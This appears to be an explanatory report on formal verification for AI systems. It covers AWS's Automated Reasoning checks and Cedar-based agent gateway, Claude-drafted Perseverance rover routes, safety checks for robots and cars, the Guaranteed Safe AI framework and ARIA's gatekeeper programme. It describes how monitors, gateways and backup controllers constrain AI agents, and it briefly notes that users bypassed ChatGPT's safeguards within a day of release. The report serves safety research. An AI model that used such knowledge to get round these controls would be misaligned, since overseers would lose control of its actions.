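PitCrew, which builds AI agents for financial firms, has three agents in production that check marketing material and regulatory forms with the same service. AWS reports that they cut cross-referencing from two weeks to 30 minutes, and the approval of a social media post from three days to 30 seconds. The second comparison overstates how much faster the software checks a post, because a post in a three-day queue spends most of that time waiting for someone to read it. There are no published error rates for either company, so it is unclear how many mistakes the faster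 reviews miss.

According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service only reports its findings, and the customer's own software has to decide whether to show an answer, rewrite it or ask for more information. An approval covers only what the rules have variables for. For example, a homework policy with no variable for forged documents might approve a late submission from a student who admits to having a fake doctor's note.

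Some customers use the service in a loop of drafting and checking. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) describes a system, built with the consultancy PwC, that drafts plans for responding to power cuts. If a plan breaks a rule or depends on an unstated assumption, the system uses that finding to rewrite the plan. This design is close to the first view, but AWS doesn't name any utility that uses the system or give a success rate.

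HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, which republishes an AWS article, describes a design for hospitals. A model drafts a compliance checklist, the service checks each item, and the model rewrites an invalid item up to three times. The article also describes an education company that checks every answer to a student against ten rules and cut its response time from 8–13 seconds to 1.5 seconds. Students would notice a 13-second wait after every message, but an engineer whose review used to take eight hours wouldn't mind it.

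AWS sells a separate service for agents that act, and this one does block calls. It became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It follows the third view, in that a gateway between the agent and its tools tests every call against written rules.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop whose agent may offer bulk discounts only to platinum customers who order at least 50 items, and never on limited editions or seasonal products. The model supplies the order quantity, but the customer's status comes from a login token that the model can't alter. The gateway blocks any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. Like a preemptive shield, the gateway also limits the model's options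 in advance by hiding tools that the rules would always deny.

The rules are written in Cedar, a language without loops, so a check usually takes time proportional to the size of its input, which is fast enough for a conversation. Cedar also has no stored state, so a rule can't access earlier calls. To require a check for flown flights before a cancellation, the designer would have to include the result of that check in the request. The gateway also doesn't look ahead, so it can't prevent dead ends.

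A language model can draft the Cedar rules from plain English, and a program based on automated reasoning then checks them for mistakes. It can detect a refund rule that never applies because it requires the customer to be both gold and platinum. It can also show that a change makes the rules more permissive. In one of AWS's examples, an extra condition looks stricter but belongs to an exception, so the new rule allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one would have blocked. Like other formal checks, the program can't determine whether the rules match what the company wanted.

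### The Perseverance drives

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres and 246 metres across Mars on routes that Claude had drafted. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world. A signal from Earth takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover live. For 28 years, human drivers have instead studied the terrain and sent rovers a list of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart.

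Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the fullest account of the drafting. JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and advice from years of driving the rover. Using orbital images and slope data, Claude identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and built a path out of ten-metre segments. It then criticised and revised the route, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format JPL uses for its Mars rovers.

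The engineers ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, to check its projected positions and look for hazards. The simulation covered more than 500,000 telemetry variables, which are measurements a rover reports about itself. The engineers also reviewed the route and, according to Anthropic, made only minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures that Claude hadn't seen showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly, so the engineers divided the route more finely there. JPL says the AI created the route without input from human route planners, which describes the draft more accurately than the version sent to Mars.

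The rover's AutoNav system could steer around obstacles between waypoints, though it can't plan far ahead. The second drive took two and a half hours. A NASA map shows that the rover stayed very close to the planned path.

These checks made verification part of the process, but they didn't prove that the route was feasible. VAL also runs a plan through a model, and that run amounts to a proof because each action in the model has exactly one outcome. A rover's wheels, however, may slip a little or a lot, depending on the sand, and one simulated drive covers only one possibility. The figure of 500,000 counts the variables in the simulation, not the drives simulated. A proof would have to cover every surface that fits the images, just as the water tank's shield covers every possible outflow, and the images would have to be good enough to rule out soft sand. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into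 a sand trap, a dead end that no later command could get it out of.

Human review isn't a proof either, but it can catch mistakes that a simulation misses, especially when the reviewers have information that the drafter lacked. Here the engineers also had ground-level pictures. If they had looked only at the orbital images Claude used, they might have accepted the corridor as it was.

There was plenty of time for both checks. The rover follows a plan that people send in advance, so the planners have hours between drives, and a simulation that takes minutes or even an hour causes little delay. A car that has 50 milliseconds for each decision couldn't wait for either check. The simulation also didn't add a new step, because JPL already uses it every day for routes that people plan.

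JPL engineers estimate that drafting with Claude will halve the time needed to plan a route. The remaining time is presumably spent on data preparation, simulation and review, so a faster model would save little more. To save much more time, JPL would have to speed up the checks or trust the drafts enough to review them less closely.

Two successful drives are weak evidence for doing that. If half of Claude's routes were bad enough to fail, two in a row would still succeed a quarter of the time, and engineers had corrected these routes before the drives. It would be more useful to know how many corrections engineers make per route over dozens of drives, and how many of those corrections prevent a serious failure.

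### Robots, cars and power systems

Robots and cars need faster checks than a Mars rover. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, survey ways of stating what a learned policy must do and checking that it does so. One notation, signal temporal logic, adds numerical thresholds and time intervals to temporal logic. For example, the rule that a car must stay at least 12 metres behind the car in front for the next 10 seconds is

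□[0,10] (gap ≥ 12).

A program can score a planned path by its smallest margin. If the required gap is 12 metres, a path that would shrink the gap to 15 metres scores 3, and one that would shrink it to 10 metres scores −2. A planner can use the score to choose among a model's proposals or to see how far a rejected path is from passing.

The score applies to one predicted future. To cover every future that the traffic model allows, a checker can compute a reachable set, which contains every state the system could get into. Suppose the car in front is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After one second it will have moved between 16 and 21.5 metres, a range of 5.5 metres. After two seconds the range grows to 22 metres, from 24 to 46.

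A path that avoids the whole range is safe whatever the other driver does within those limits. But the range grows with the square of the time, so the check soon rejects almost every path in heavy traffic. The check is therefore better suited to certifying the next second or two, followed by a safe stop, than to certifying a long plan.

Manganaris and colleagues distinguish verification, which covers every execution of a model, from falsification, which searches for an execution that breaks the rule. Falsification can show that a policy is unsafe, but a failed search doesn't certify that the policy is safe. It can still be useful for a neural network that is too complicated to verify.

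REINS and Steins;Gate Drive, the two driving systems described earlier, ran only in simulation. Testing has gone a little further with robots, since a real arm carried out most of Meta-Ctrl's plans in a small test.

The 2026 power-system results also come from simulation. No real battery or power station followed the schedules that CGPA produced, so the speedup that Zhou and colleagues measured applies only to computing time.

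Simulation makes certified plans look more dependable than they are, because the verifier and the simulated battery can use the same equations. A certified plan then can't fail unless someone deliberately adds errors. A household trial would need to measure how far the real battery departs from the model. It wouldn't need a faster verifier, because a battery that acts once an hour leaves plenty of time for the check.

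### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposals would apply formal guarantees to AI systems that could cause great harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate safety to the kind of standard that applies to aircraft and nuclear power plants. Their framework has three parts:

- A world model predicts how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
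- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For the battery, the world model is the set of transitions, and the safety specification is the set of limits on its charge. The framework extends the same idea to systems whose effects are uncertain and much harder to describe.

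Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide enough confidence. They note that ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also conclude that a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles. That overstates what the test shows, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing it without any. The test result may also stop applying if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

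They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. The lower levels consist of kinds of testing. A strong guarantee requires at least level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the system's possible behaviour it has yet to cover. JPL's simulation would fall well below that level, although it was good enough for two rover drives with engineers in charge.

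For a self-driving car, the specification in their example is a ranked set of rules, and the world model covers a defined range of roads, weather and behaviour by other drivers. Monitors in the car check whether conditions are still within that range. If conditions fall outside it, a backup system takes over, which has fewer rules to satisfy and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings. In heavy fog, for instance, it might only have to bring the car to a safe stop.

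It may be impossible to model much of the world this accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1%, this is 97.6% for 24 steps but 36.8% for 1,000 steps. A small modelling error may therefore be acceptable for a day's battery schedule but not for a system that has to run for months without a fresh check.

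They also point out that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't provide a model where none exists. Another of their examples is an AI system that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments. It would need a world model that describes the human body and a specification that defines a correct diagnosis. Both are far harder to write than the rules for a car on a known type of road.

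### ARIA's gatekeeper

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build a system of this kind. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, called the central idea a "gatekeeper". It would work as follows:

1. AI models help experts write a mathematical model of the surroundings and a safety specification, and people review every change.
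2. A training process produces a controller designed to be easy to verify, and an AI model searches for a proof that it is safe.
3. A formally verified checker accepts the proof only if it shows that, from every plausible starting condition, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most a chosen limit.
4. The controller goes into operation if it passes.

This certifies a controller in advance rather than each of its plans. For systems that must act in real time, Dalrymple also describes a check before each action, similar to the predictive safety filter discussed earlier. If a verifier can't certify in time that a backup controller would still be very likely to restore safety, the backup takes over. An industrial plant could run a learned policy this way without trusting it, if the backup were reliable and the model of the plant were good enough.

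ARIA planned to demonstrate the gatekeeper in at least one practical area, such as grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials or mobile networks. The system would have to meet its specification and also outperform existing operations. ARIA put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion for 2022–23, so even a small improvement could be worth a lot. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for a first phase of applications and planned a second phase worth £8.4 million. Nine teams took part, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

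Until late 2025, ARIA planned to give £18 million to one organisation to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. A dedicated team therefore seemed less valuable, because ordinary commercial models would probably soon have many of the abilities it was meant to develop. Dalrymple expected to select no team, and ARIA stopped the competition for the funding shortly before applications closed.

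Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as programme director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She gives two reasons for the change in *Safeguarded AI*. One is the pace of AI progress, which led ARIA to move the £18 million to open-source tools for writing specifications and checking proofs. The other is that countries have become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with secure software.

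Most of the planned applications ended with their first phase. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* confirms that the agency dropped the second call for projects on power grids, supply chains and other physical systems. Existing projects can run to completion, and a few may get extensions. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes, and begun working with industrial partners.

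ARIA says it had hoped to show a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service, assuming that dangerous models might not become openly available. It now considers that assumption false. It doesn't report that the gatekeeper failed on a power grid or anywhere else. The programme therefore still hasn't tested the main question behind the original plan, whether a certified controller can run a grid better than existing methods.

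Cybersecurity has a clearer precedent in HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified software withstood attacks by experts, including on a crewed helicopter. Software is also easier to model than a power grid, because its code determines most of what it does. ARIA now funds teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each system. These attacks can expose gaps in a proof's assumptions, which the proof itself can't reveal.

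Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications, and describes a certified combination of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. But the programme ends in late 2027, and ARIA hasn't decided whether to open another call for applications before then.
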